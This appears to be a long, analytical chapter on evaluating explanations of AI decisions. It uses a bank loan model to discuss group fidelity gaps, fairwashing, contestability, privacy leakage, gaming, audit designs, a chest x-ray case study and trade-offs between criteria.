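Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, define two measures of unequal fidelity:

maximum gap from average = largest, over all groups, of (average fidelity for everyone − average fidelity for the group)

mean gap between groups = average, over all pairs of groups, of | fidelity for one − fidelity for the other |

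Suppose the bank explains its network with a simple surrogate model. The surrogate reaches the same decision as the network for 95% of 800 applicants under 60 and for 80% of 200 older ones. Its average fidelity is 92%, but the maximum gap from that average is 12 points and the gap between the groups is 15. For one in five older applicants, the surrogate explains a decision the network didn't make. With 200 older applicants, the 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. With 20, it would be about 18 points, so conclusions about small groups need more data.

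Balagopalan and colleagues computed these gaps for four standard datasets. The table shows the results for LIME explanations of neural networks, in percentage points.

| What the network predicts | Groups | Maximum gap from average | Mean gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Two sexes | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Death in intensive care | Two sexes | 0.8 | 1.4 |
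| Reoffending | Two racial groups | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The majority group can get the worst explanations. In the income data, men were the majority and got worse explanations than women. We can infer this because the gap between the worse-explained sex and the average is a third of the gap between the sexes, which means the better-explained sex made up about a third of the records.

SHAP showed no gap when it used every feature, because its scores always add up to the model's output. This is little evidence of SHAP's quality, since scores can add up to the right total and still divide it wrongly among the features. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited the explanations to fewer features, as a bank does when it lists four reasons.

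*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) compared explanations of texts about women and men, using six explanation methods and five language models. Of 5,040 comparisons, 72.4% showed a statistically significant gap in fidelity, stability or simplicity, and 54.8% showed a significant gap of at least 0.2 standard deviations. The second figure is more useful, because with more than a thousand texts per group even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. A gap of 0.2 is still modest, since a random explanation from the group with better explanations would score higher than a random one from the other group about 56% of the time.

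Some of these tasks asked the model to identify the gender in a sentence, so it had to treat the two groups differently. On descriptions of criminal defendants, which are closer to a real use, 63% of the runs had a significant gap in ordinary sufficiency or comprehensiveness, but fewer than 40% had one on versions of these metrics that partly mask words instead of deleting them.

A gap between groups can also come from the model's confidence. If a model starts at 0.9 for men and 0.6 for women, deleting words can lower its confidence by up to 0.9 for men but only 0.6 for women. The evaluator should therefore score random word rankings for each group and compare how far the explanations beat them. *Fairness and Explainability* (2022) uses a different measure with a similar weakness, which removes the most important feature from each input and compares how much accuracy each group loses. A smaller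 loss for older applicants might mean that their explanations are worse, or that the network relies on several features for them and no single one matters much.

To examine whether such gaps could harm people, Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law school admissions officer who uses a model and its explanations. When the fidelity gap was larger, the officer's decisions also differed more in accuracy between men and women. They estimate that over 200 of some 60,000 yearly applicants could get a wrong decision as a result. But they assumed that explanations affect people as they did in an earlier study of a different task, and they call for studies with real users.

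### Whether people notice discrimination and act on it

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked people (roughly 350, judging by the paper's statistics) to predict whether borrowers on a lending website would repay on time. Most details in the borrowers' profiles were real, but the researchers added a gender or a university to each one and trained models that were biased against women. Some models used gender directly, while others used only the university, which revealed a borrower's gender if she had attended a women's college.

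In each round of ten profiles, the AI predicted repayment for two of five women and three of five men. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives a parity of 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67, where 1 would mean equal treatment. Some participants also saw a chart of each feature's influence on the prediction. The table shows how the explanations changed the results.

| Effect of adding explanations | Model uses gender | Model uses university |
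|---|---|---|
| Participants' rating of the model's fairness | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Share of women participants approved | −13 points | −7 points |
| Parity of participants' decisions | −0.13 | −0.10 |

When the explanations showed gender, people recognised that the model was unfair but still approved fewer women. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped people rationalise the unfair predictions. When the explanations showed only the university, people didn't recognise the bias and followed it more.

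Participants gained accuracy by repeating the bias in the data, which the researchers had constructed so that women repaid less often. Accuracy rose by about four points with the gender model and two with the university model, so a study that measured only accuracy would have counted both sets of explanations as successes. Repeating bias can also raise measured accuracy at the bank if its records of past loans reflect earlier discrimination.

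Between two rounds, the researchers told participants that the AI had failed a parity test with a threshold of 0.8. They also told some participants which universities were women's colleges. Among people who had explanations of the university model, parity rose by 0.10 after the first disclosure alone and by 0.16 after both. This mostly reversed the drop in parity that the explanations had caused, since parity was no longer significantly different from that of people who had received neither explanations nor disclosures. Because everyone received some disclosure, part of the rise may have come from practice.

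Goyal and colleagues summarise two earlier experiments that found other problems. Schoeffer and colleagues found that people who saw a protected feature highlighted thought the AI was less fair and overrode it more often, even when this made the decisions less fair. Wang and colleagues found that explanations led to more unfair decisions, and that the effect persisted after participants lost access to the AI.

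Explanations that describe the bias itself may work better. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested such explanations on parole decisions and reports that they suppressed some bias. Racial bias appeared harder to suppress than bias by sex, even though the explanations were designed to expose racial bias. The explanations did not significantly reduce automation bias.

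A bank that runs its own test should record separately whether officers notice the discrimination and what they decide. It should also include a fair network, because otherwise an officer who calls every network unfair would get a perfect score.

### Whether explanations only make a model look fair

An explanation can hide discrimination even if its fidelity is equal for every group. Suppose the bank's network approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. A surrogate model refuses ten of the men the network approved, approves ten of the women it refused, and agrees with the network about everyone else. The surrogate therefore approves 50 of each sex, and its fidelity is 90% for both, so the fidelity gap is zero. Anyone who judged the network by this surrogate would conclude that it treated the sexes equally.

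Researchers call the deliberate use of such explanations "fairwashing". To detect it, the evaluator should record the direction of the surrogate's errors. The surrogate's approval rate is ten points too low for men and ten points too high for women, and the 20-point difference between these errors is exactly the discrimination that the surrogate leaves out. Balagopalan and colleagues use both measures of agreement and a measure of this kind, based on the average signed difference between the two models' outputs.

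In studies with people, the evaluator has to compare perceived fairness with a separate measure of actual fairness. *Explaining Models* (2019) tested four styles of explanation with more than 160 online workers. Some styles made people more confident that an algorithm was fair, while people considered others inherently less fair. The styles also differed in which problems they were better at exposing. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, explanations of individual outcomes, such as those showing the results for similar people, helped reveal unequal treatment between cases. General descriptions of how features influence decisions made the model seem fairer.

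Perceptions of the university model in Goyal and colleagues' experiment were misleading. With explanations, participants rated the model 0.69 points more predictable and no less fair, yet their decisions became less equal. If the bank had relied on a survey alone, it would have seen the favourable ratings and missed this harm. The participants were also deciding about other people, and refused applicants might judge the same explanations quite differently, so the bank would need to survey them too.

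### Contestability

A decision is contestable if the person it affects can challenge it and get it changed when it is wrong. An explanation helps by showing the person what to challenge, but they also need somewhere to send the appeal and someone with the authority to reverse the decision. If a bank asks applicants whether they feel able to appeal, it measures only their confidence. It would learn more by counting the errors applicants find in their files, the appeals they make, and the appeals that succeed.

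Suppose the bank sends each of 2,000 refused applicants either the old or the new version of its notice, chosen at random. An independent review of a sample suggests that about one refusal in ten was wrong.

| Outcome | Old notice | New notice |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly refused (estimate) | 100 | 100 |
| File errors that applicants reported | 20 | 50 |
| Appeals | 60 | 150 |
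| Appeals upheld | 24 | 45 |
| Share of appeals upheld | 40% | 30% |
| Share of wrong refusals reversed | 24% | 45% |

If all the upheld appeals come from people the bank wrongly refused, the new notice almost doubles the number of errors it corrects. The share of appeals that succeed falls from 40% to 30% because more people whom the bank rightly refused also appeal. A manager who looked only at that share would think the new notice had made things worse. The notice's drawback is the extra 69 unsuccessful appeals, which take up staff time and may give applicants false hope.

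The number of appeals alone is no better, because few appeals might mean that the decisions are good, that the notices are incomprehensible, or that people have given up. The review of a sample distinguishes these cases, and the reviewers should not see who appealed. The bank should also break the results down by group, because people with more education, time or money may find it easier to appeal and could benefit most from a notice.

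A laboratory study can measure the first step. Participants receive an invented applicant's file and the resulting notice. The file contains a planted error, such as a missed payment that belongs to someone else. The evaluator counts how many participants find the error and how many object to correct entries. This can show that one notice is clearer than another, but it can't show how many applicants would appeal, because participants have nothing at stake and don't have to spend time on an appeal.

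The fairness studies above don't supply this evidence either. Goyal and colleagues used online participants and partly invented borrowers, and Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer. None of their results show how often real people who received an explanation got a wrong decision reversed.

### Choosing the convenient explanation

Recipients who want to contest a decision have interests opposed to the provider's. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues warned that explanations produced after the fact are poorly suited to such situations. Different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same decision, and there is often no agreed way to tell which is correct, so the provider can pick the one that suits its interests.

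An auditor can measure how much choice the provider has over the reasons it gives. Suppose the bank could defend any of three attribution methods. For 1,000 refusals, the auditor runs all three and checks whether postcode, which may reveal race, is among the top four reasons. All three methods list it in 120 cases, and at least one lists it in 300. In the 180 cases where the methods disagree, the bank could decide whether to mention postcode by choosing its method. To find out whether the bank abused that choice, the auditor would also have to compare the notices it sent with those the other methods would have produced, and check whether it had fixed its method before seeing the results.

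Selection can happen without bad intentions, for instance if a company keeps whichever version users prefer. Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, describe software that produces a running commentary for an AI playing the video game *Frogger*. One version drew only on the area around the frog that the AI used, while the other could draw on the whole screen, including things the AI had not considered. Participants preferred detailed commentary where the context allowed it. A company that followed this preference might well choose the version less faithful to the AI.

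### What explanations reveal about people and models

*Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Dara and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of attack that use explanations. An attacker can work out whether a person's record was in the training data, infer missing details about someone, or build a copy of the model. These attacks may therefore harm past customers, the applicant or the provider.

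The team tested the second kind on data about income, credit, reoffending and hospital readmission. The attacker saw only attribution scores and tried to infer sex, race or age group. The models used these attributes as inputs, so the explanations included scores for them, which probably made the task easier. If a model adds a point for men and subtracts one for women, the score for sex reveals the applicant's sex. But Allana and colleagues cite earlier work in which the attack also succeeded against models trained without the sensitive attribute, so removing it from the data may not be enough to prevent the attack.

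They then tried three defences. Training the model on artificial records reduced the attack's success in only 48% of cases. Differentially private training, which adds noise so that no single record has much influence, did so in 44%. It also made the models worse. In the most extreme case, accuracy on the credit data fell from 75% to 38%.

Adding noise to the finished explanations worked far better. It reduced the attack's success in 119 of 128 tests, by up to 49.47%, and left the model's accuracy unchanged. (The paper at one point applies the resulting figure of 93% to all 352 tests, which its results for the other two defences rule out.)

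The measured loss of fidelity was small. On three metrics, including faithfulness correlation, scores mostly stayed close to those of the original explanations. The main exception was the SmoothGrad method, whose sufficiency fell on two of the four datasets. The faithfulness estimate also fell in two isolated cases.

This result is suspiciously good, because noise that stops an attacker from inferring a person's sex from the scores should also make at least some scores less accurate. The metrics may not have been sensitive enough to detect this loss, particularly as faithfulness correlation proved unreliable in earlier tests. Scoring pure noise with the same metrics would help to show whether they were. Even if the average loss is small, noise could change which four reasons appear in a particular applicant's notice. The bank would also have to store one noisy explanation per decision, because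 someone who could request new versions, each with different noise, could average the noise away.

An evaluator can measure how much explanations reveal about a model by training two copies of it, one on its decisions alone and one on its decisions with explanations. If the first copy agrees with the original in 85% of new cases and the second in 95%, the explanations have raised agreement by ten percentage points. That increase is bad for a bank that wants to keep its model secret, though an outside auditor might welcome it.

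### Improving and gaming

Loan applicants can respond to a counterfactual by paying off a debt, which makes them safer borrowers, or by moving it to where the bank can't see it, which only makes them look safer. The bank wants to encourage the first and prevent the second, but its model may give the same score in both cases.

Repayment can help show whether applicants who follow a bank's advice become more creditworthy or only raise their scores. Suppose 1,000 applicants follow the advice, reapply and get loans, and 90 of them default. Among 1,000 borrowers with the same scores who received no advice, 50 default. The advised group's scores are too optimistic, perhaps because some people changed only what the model measures. However, people who follow advice may differ from others in ways the score doesn't capture. The comparison is fairer if the bank randomly chooses which refused applicants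 receive detailed advice and then tracks everyone in both groups.

A high rate of gaming, where applicants raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay, also shows that the model relies on a feature that doesn't cause repayment. Hiding the explanation would make this weakness harder to exploit but wouldn't fix it, and honest applicants would lose useful advice.

### Audits, field experiments and before-and-after comparisons

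Social effects are hard to attribute to an explanation. Loans take years to default, and a useful notice achieves nothing if the appeals office upholds every decision the network made. Many of the people affected never take part in a user study. Ehsan and Riedl argue that important AI systems operate within social relationships, and that research needs to look beyond one person using one machine.

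| Design | What it can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Group gaps, omitted reasons, leaks, and how the bank handles test cases | It doesn't show what real applicants do |
| Field experiment | The effect of one notice compared with another on appeals, reversals and repayment | It is slow, and applicants may share information |
| Before-and-after comparison | Changes across the whole institution | Something else may have changed at the same time |

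An audit is usually the quickest method, because the auditor can run the model on thousands of stored applications. It can also test how the bank handles appeals. If auditors submit 50 appeals with clear evidence of an error and staff uphold only 10, the appeals office is the problem, and rewriting the notice won't solve it. The auditors need the bank's permission, and should choose the cases without telling the staff who handle them.

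A field experiment gives the best evidence of cause and effect, because the bank assigns notices to applicants at random. Both versions must be lawful, so the experiment can compare a basic notice with a better one, but not with sending no notice. If applicants are likely to compare letters, the bank can randomly assign one version to each branch instead. That takes more data, because applicants at the same branch tend to be similar. With 20 branches, 100 refusals at each and a correlation of only 0.02 within branches, 2,000 letters provide as much information as about 670 independent ones.

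The bank should compare separate groups of officers, with and without explanations, rather than switch explanations on and off for the same officers. Wang and colleagues' participants kept making unfair decisions after they lost access to the AI, so an officer's results without explanations might still reflect earlier exposure to them.

Before-and-after comparisons take little effort because the bank already has the records. But if the bank had introduced a new notice in July 2026, when the amended Regulation B took effect, it could not tell which change had affected appeals. Keeping the old notice at some branches helps separate the two effects. If appeals rise from 60 to 90 per 1,000 refusals at branches with the new notice and from 60 to 80 at the others, the notice accounts for about 10 of the extra 30, provided both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

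## Putting the tests in order and settling conflicts

An evaluator has to decide which tests to run first and what to do when their results conflict. Amengual-Alcover and colleagues propose an order for evaluations in health care, called XAIHealth. It starts from an AI system that already works reasonably well. Legal and ethical checks from ALTAI, the European self-assessment list, accompany every phase.

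| Phase | What the evaluator does | ALTAI headings | If there is a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Pre-evaluation | Takes the trained model and applies explanation methods to it | Privacy; non-discrimination; societal and environmental well-being | Not specified |
| 1. Machine-centred analysis | Measures fidelity, stability and similar properties, using only validated metrics | Technical robustness; transparency | Returns to phase 0 to check the model and the explanation method |
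| 2. Human-centred assessment | Shows users the output and explanation together, and measures trust | Human oversight | Returns to phase 0 to check the interface and the wider system |
| Operation | Monitors the system in use, with review by an ethics committee | All seven | Corrects or modifies the system |

Amengual-Alcover and colleagues sensibly argue that a user's trust in an explanation is irrelevant if the explanation lacks fidelity, but their reason, that the prediction itself may be wrong, is not quite right. An explanation can be true or false whether or not the prediction is correct. As Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out in their study of fidelity metrics, a good explanation method has high fidelity for good and bad models alike. The better reason is that people may act on the explanation, so trust in a false one is misplaced even when the prediction is right.

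Stumpf and colleagues also want to establish that an explanation is technically sound before anyone runs a user study. This order also saves money. If the trial for each design takes 40 hours of officers' time and an afternoon of computing eliminates 15 of 20 designs, the bank saves 600 hours.

However, the bank need not do all the work in the order of the pass marks. If officers read "−3 for the missed payment" as a claim about how borrowers behave, testing whether it describes the model checks the wrong claim. The bank could find this out before computing anything by asking five officers what they think the explanation means.

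### The chest x-ray case

The worked example is the pneumonia detector that two radiologists rated. Amengual-Alcover and colleagues report 2,048 x-rays, an accuracy of 0.8 and heatmaps from Grad-CAM. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who ran the original study, give the number of x-rays as 2,040. Their validation results cover 57 x-rays with COVID-19 pneumonia and 617 without. The model found 46 of the 57 cases but raised 127 false alarms, so only 27% of its alarms were correct. A program that always answered "no COVID-19" would have been 92% accurate while missing every case. False alarms may be tolerable in a screening tool, but an accuracy of 0.8 is not enough to show that the model was ready for phase 1.

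The check for discrimination was also weak. Amengual-Alcover and colleagues conclude that the system avoids discrimination, but they report no error rates by sex or age. Anonymising the images protects patients' privacy but does not show that the model works equally well for all of them.

In phase 1, the team did not measure fidelity, although they call it the most crucial machine-centred criterion. They excluded every fidelity metric for lack of validation, partly because none of the ten metrics that Hedström and colleagues tested was perfect. But the local Lipschitz estimate, which the team used to measure stability, was one of those ten, and its overall score of 0.62 was lower than the 0.70 for pixel-flipping, a fidelity metric.

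Amengual-Alcover and colleagues defend their choice by saying that the local Lipschitz estimate was the only stability metric to pass two further tests, one on perfect explanations and one on random noise. But Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who designed those tests, say the tests can only rule out bad metrics, so a metric that passes may still fail on a real system.

An imperfect fidelity test would have been better than none, because it can still expose a bad explanation. The team could have tried Grad-CAM on artificial images with known answers, or covered the highlighted part of each x-ray to see whether the output changed. Testing was particularly warranted because the researchers in the original study chose Grad-CAM knowing that it can misplace the important region, which they considered a realistic feature of the experiment. If the radiologists had liked the heatmaps, the system could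 have gone into use without anyone knowing whether they were true, which the order of the phases was supposed to prevent.

The mean stability score was 0.082, with a standard deviation of 0.108. Amengual-Alcover and colleagues treat 0 as the best possible score and 1 as the worst, and accept scores in the best tenth of that range, up to 0.1. But the metric divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input, so it can exceed 1, as it did for the toy bank's correct attribution, which scored 2.

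As with the toy bank's income, the score depends on units. Rescaling pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1 without changing the heatmaps would turn a score of 0.082 into about 21. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who proposed the metric, say that no single value is ideal and use the score only to compare methods. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves an upper bound for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an input. The bound is the model's largest gradient divided by twice the smoothing width, so it differs from model to model. The meaning of a limit of 0.1 therefore depends on the model and the units.

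Even on the team's own scale, at least one heatmap failed. The scores had a mean of 0.082 and a standard deviation of 0.108. If they had all been between 0 and 0.1, the standard deviation could have been at most √(0.082 × 0.018) = 0.038, so at least one heatmap must have scored about 0.22 or more. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), which the team cites for the metric, calls for a worst-case measure for each input. Averaging the worst cases over many x-rays can hide the patients whose heatmaps are least stable.

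In phase 2, both radiologists showed low trust, so Amengual-Alcover and colleagues sent the system back to phase 0 and judged it unsuitable for use until trust was restored. Stopping it was reasonable, but the trust scores don't show what to repair. The original study's follow-up questions and other results suggest several causes:

- **The model.** In one case both radiologists rejected a prediction that was simply wrong.
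- **The heatmap.** One radiologist rejected a correct prediction despite agreeing that the x-ray showed disease.
- **The interface.** Trust fell when the display included more of the less important pixels.
- **The diagnosis.** The radiologists disagreed with each other about whether one x-ray showed disease.

The researchers also suspected a general bias against AI. To separate some of these causes, they could show one group of radiologists the prediction alone, another the prediction with the heatmap, and a third the prediction with the same heatmap drawn as a thin outline. If radiologists accept 75 of 100 correct predictions shown alone but only 20 with the heatmap, the main problem is the heatmap or its display. If acceptance rises to 60 with the outline, most of the loss came from the display. If it stays at 20, the team should examine the heatmap's content. A more persuasive interface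 could restore trust without improving anything else, so restored trust would not prove that the problem was fixed.

### Fidelity against simplicity

Even with the tests in a sensible order, one explanation may score better on one criterion and another explanation on a different one. It helps to know whether such a conflict is a proven limit or only a tendency, because a better method may remove a tendency.

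Fidelity and simplicity inevitably conflict for some models. If a credit model adds up scores from 50 columns, four reasons can't describe it completely. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves a stronger result for graph neural networks, which process data about linked items. On some tasks, the smallest explanation that distinguishes the classes has a fidelity of zero. The paper measures fidelity as the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, which is zero if either of them is.

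A bank can face the same problem. Suppose it refuses anyone who has a missed payment or a past bankruptcy, and an applicant has both. The missed payment is sufficient for the refusal but not necessary, because the bank would have refused the applicant for the bankruptcy anyway. Naming only the missed payment scores 2 × 1 × 0 / (1 + 0) = 0, while naming both scores 1. The theorem covers only some tasks. If a model uses a single column, for example, an explanation can be both short and complete.

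The bank should measure how much fidelity each additional feature adds. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes a proposal to evaluate explanations along the whole curve from maximum fidelity to minimum complexity. Suppose a surrogate model agrees with the network on 85% of decisions with four features, 94% with eight and 96% with twenty. Eight may suit a loan officer, while a developer looking for a rare fault needs all twenty. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that people auditing a model do better with faithful explanations, even complex ones. A refusal notice may have to be short, but the bank can't shorten it by dropping a principal reason.

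### Fidelity against stability

Explanations meant to help people change a decision also face a proven limit. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) shows that no attribution method can always point to a change that would help and also produce attributions that always vary smoothly with the input.

Suppose a bank approves loans of up to 10,000 without security and loans of at least 20,000 secured on a house, but refuses everything in between. Applicants can change the amount they ask for by up to 6,000. Someone who wants 11,000 has to ask for less, so the attribution for the loan amount should be negative. Someone who wants 19,000 has to ask for more, so it should be positive. If the attribution changes smoothly between these amounts, it must be zero at some amount between them. An applicant who asks for that amount gets no advice, although they could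 get approval by changing it by 5,000 or less.

The proof shows that every method fails for some model, but not every model causes the problem. Under the toy bank's points rule, more income always helps, so an explanation can give income the same weight of +2 for everyone and be both stable and useful.

Some instability comes from the explanation method alone, and removing it does not reduce fidelity. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that the model's confidence fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the heatmap changed greatly. Yeh and colleagues prove that when an explanation is much more sensitive than the model, its infidelity must be large for at least some nearby inputs. Reducing this excess sensitivity can therefore make an explanation both more stable and more faithful.

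The rest of the instability comes from the model. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves an upper bound on how much an explanation can change when the input changes. The bound is the change in the input multiplied by two rates: how fast the model's output can change with the input, and how fast the explanation can change with the output. If these rates are 4 and 0.5, an input change of 0.1 can change the explanation by up to 0.2. The paper also constructs a case that reaches the bound, so no tighter bound holds for every model.

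Smoothing an explanation can reduce its fidelity without making it more stable, and sometimes it makes both worse. Tadesse and colleagues tested SmoothGrad on simple functions and found that more smoothing reduced fidelity on a cubic function without improving stability. The gradient of *x*³ is 3*x*², which is 3 at *x* = 1 and 12 at *x* = 2. Averaging over random noise with a standard deviation of 1 adds 3 to both, giving 6 and 15. The two explanations still differ by 9, but each is now too high by 3. For an exponential function, the same smoothing multiplies every gradient by about 1.65, which increases both the errors and the differences between neighbouring explanations.

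Changing the model may help more. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), adversarial training, which exposes a network to deliberately disturbed images, produced sparser heatmaps but lowered ordinary accuracy and could harm one kind of stability. Adding a smoothing step inside the network improved that stability without lowering fidelity. But the study measured fidelity with a version of ROAD, which Song and colleagues found tends to reward blurred heatmaps. The fidelity result would be more convincing if a test without that bias confirmed it.

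How much stability the bank should want depends on what the explanation is for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think an explanation for debugging a model should probably include the unstable influences on it, while someone who wants to understand the underlying phenomenon needs the stable ones.

### Detail against privacy and gaming

For a simple model, exact detail necessarily reveals the rule. If the toy bank tells someone who earns 30,000 that income contributed six points, they can work out that each 10,000 is worth two. A notice that gives the exact contribution of every feature reveals every weight that applies to the applicant. For a complicated model, exact detail only tends to reveal the rule, so the bank has to measure the risk using attacks like those in Allana and colleagues' experiments.

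How much detail the bank should give depends on who receives it and what they could do with it. An auditor under a duty of confidentiality can see the exact scores, while an applicant may need only the reasons and one or two verified changes. Gaming matters less when a feature is hard to fake, or when changing it makes repayment more likely. The risk of gaming doesn't excuse the bank from giving information that the law requires.

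### Persuasiveness against appropriate reliance

Persuasive explanations and overreliance tend to occur together because the features that make an explanation convincing, such as fluent wording, can accompany wrong advice as well as right advice. But nobody has shown that a persuasive explanation must cause overreliance. An explanation that convinced people only when the advice was right would persuade them without causing it.

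Suppose the bank tests two explanations of its network, which is correct on 80 of 100 applications. Officers who see version A accept 90% of the network's correct recommendations and 80% of its wrong ones. Officers who see version B accept 80% of the correct recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, 80 of 100 right | 72 | 4 | 76 |
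| Version B, 80 of 100 right | 64 | 12 | 76 |
| Version A, 70 of 100 right | 63 | 6 | 69 |
| Version B, 70 of 100 right | 56 | 18 | 74 |

The two versions tie with the present network. The bank should choose B if following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice, or if it expects the network to become less accurate, for example during a recession unlike anything in the training data.

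### Minimum standards and weighted totals

One way to settle such conflicts is to weight each criterion and add up the scores. Tadesse and colleagues go further and compute the attribution that minimises a weighted sum of losses, with weights the user can set. Users can inspect these weights, unlike the hidden compromises in methods such as LIME. But the team's experiments used mathematical functions and images, so they don't show whether people can choose good weights.

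A weighted sum can also produce false explanations by design. The bank in the earlier example ignores missed payments for incomes of 30,000 or more, so the correct attributions for two applicants just above and just below that income are 0 and −3. If fidelity has a weight of 0.8 and stability 0.2, Tadesse and colleagues' formula gives −0.75 and −2.25 for them. The first applicant would be told that the missed payment lowered their score when it had no effect.

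Totals can mislead in the same way when the bank compares methods. In this example, all the scores run from 0 to 1 and higher is better:

| | Fidelity | Stability | Simplicity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Method B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Method A has the higher average, although its explanations are mostly wrong about the model. A minimum fidelity of 0.60 would have excluded it. Doubling the weight of fidelity also puts B ahead, by 0.71 to 0.63, but then the winner depends on the choice of weight. Weighted totals also need comparable scales, and a stability score with no upper limit can dominate the sum if someone changes its units.

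A minimum standard can pass one method and fail another when the difference between them is only noise, as it might be with scores of 0.61 and 0.59. The bank should therefore require the whole margin of error to lie above the minimum. A minimum can also be too strict. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues that any interpretation will differ from the model's reasoning on some inputs, so it is unproductive to judge explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. A standard should specify how much error is acceptable for the purpose. The bank may accept none in the counterfactuals in its refusal letters, because it can check each one.

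The two approaches work best together. The bank can set minimums to rule out failures that no other quality could make up for, and use weights only to choose among the explanations that pass. Stumpf and colleagues say that it is rarely feasible to optimise every criterion at once, so they set priorities according to how the explanation will be used. For an audit, they emphasise fidelity, stability, the range of cases explained, self-reported trust and the auditor's actual understanding, and consider human–AI performance irrelevant. Legal duties belong among the minimums. Zhang and colleagues warn against trading ethical obligations for technical scores without an ethical argument.

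XAIHealth already uses minimum standards, which is one of its strengths. Its x-ray case went wrong because the system was allowed to go ahead even though nobody had measured one of the criteria. A missing result for an essential criterion should count as a failure until someone supplies one.

### Reporting and retesting

Zhang and colleagues mention "fact sheets", a format by Sokol and Flach for documenting the assumptions and claims behind an evaluation. For the bank, such a document should state:

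- the recipient, the purpose and the exact claim that the explanation makes
- the versions of the model, explanation method and interface, and the data used to test them
- the model's errors of each kind, compared with a trivial rule such as always giving the commonest answer
- each minimum standard, who set it and why, and whether the result was a pass, a fail or not measured
- the spread of results, the worst cases and any differences between groups, as well as the averages
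- which conflicts arose, what the bank gave up and who approved the choice
- the conditions under which the results stop being valid

The last item covers when staff should test again. Amengual-Alcover and colleagues require monitoring during operation but leave the details to future work. Not every change requires repeating the whole evaluation.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| The bank retrains the network | Model accuracy and all machine-centred tests, then a trial with officers if the pattern of errors has changed |
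| The bank moves the pass mark | All counterfactuals, and the choice of principal reasons if it depends on applicants who only just passed |
| An update changes the explanation software | Fidelity, stability and a comparison of old and new explanations |
| Designers change the screen or wording | Understanding and reliance |
| Applicants no longer resemble those in the test data | Model accuracy and fidelity, for each group |
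| The law changes, or researchers find a fault in a metric | Every result that relied on the old rule or metric |

Officers' behaviour can also change while the system stays the same. Suppose officers accepted 25% of wrong recommendations in the original trial, and the bank now adds 50 past applications with wrong recommendations to their queues each month. If their behaviour had not changed, they would accept about 12 or 13 of these in an average month, and 19 or more in only about 3% of months, so 19 is a reasonable trigger. The chance of at least one false alarm over a year is still roughly 30%, so the bank should first respond by testing a larger sample.

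The bank should also schedule tests when nothing seems to have changed. Stumpf and colleagues distinguish regular audits, such as those for renewing a certificate, from audits that follow a failure. They point out that the people harmed often play no part in audits after a failure, because they don't realise what happened or lack the means to challenge it. A refused applicant who received a convincing but false reason sees no reason to complain, so the bank can't wait for complaints before rechecking its explanations.
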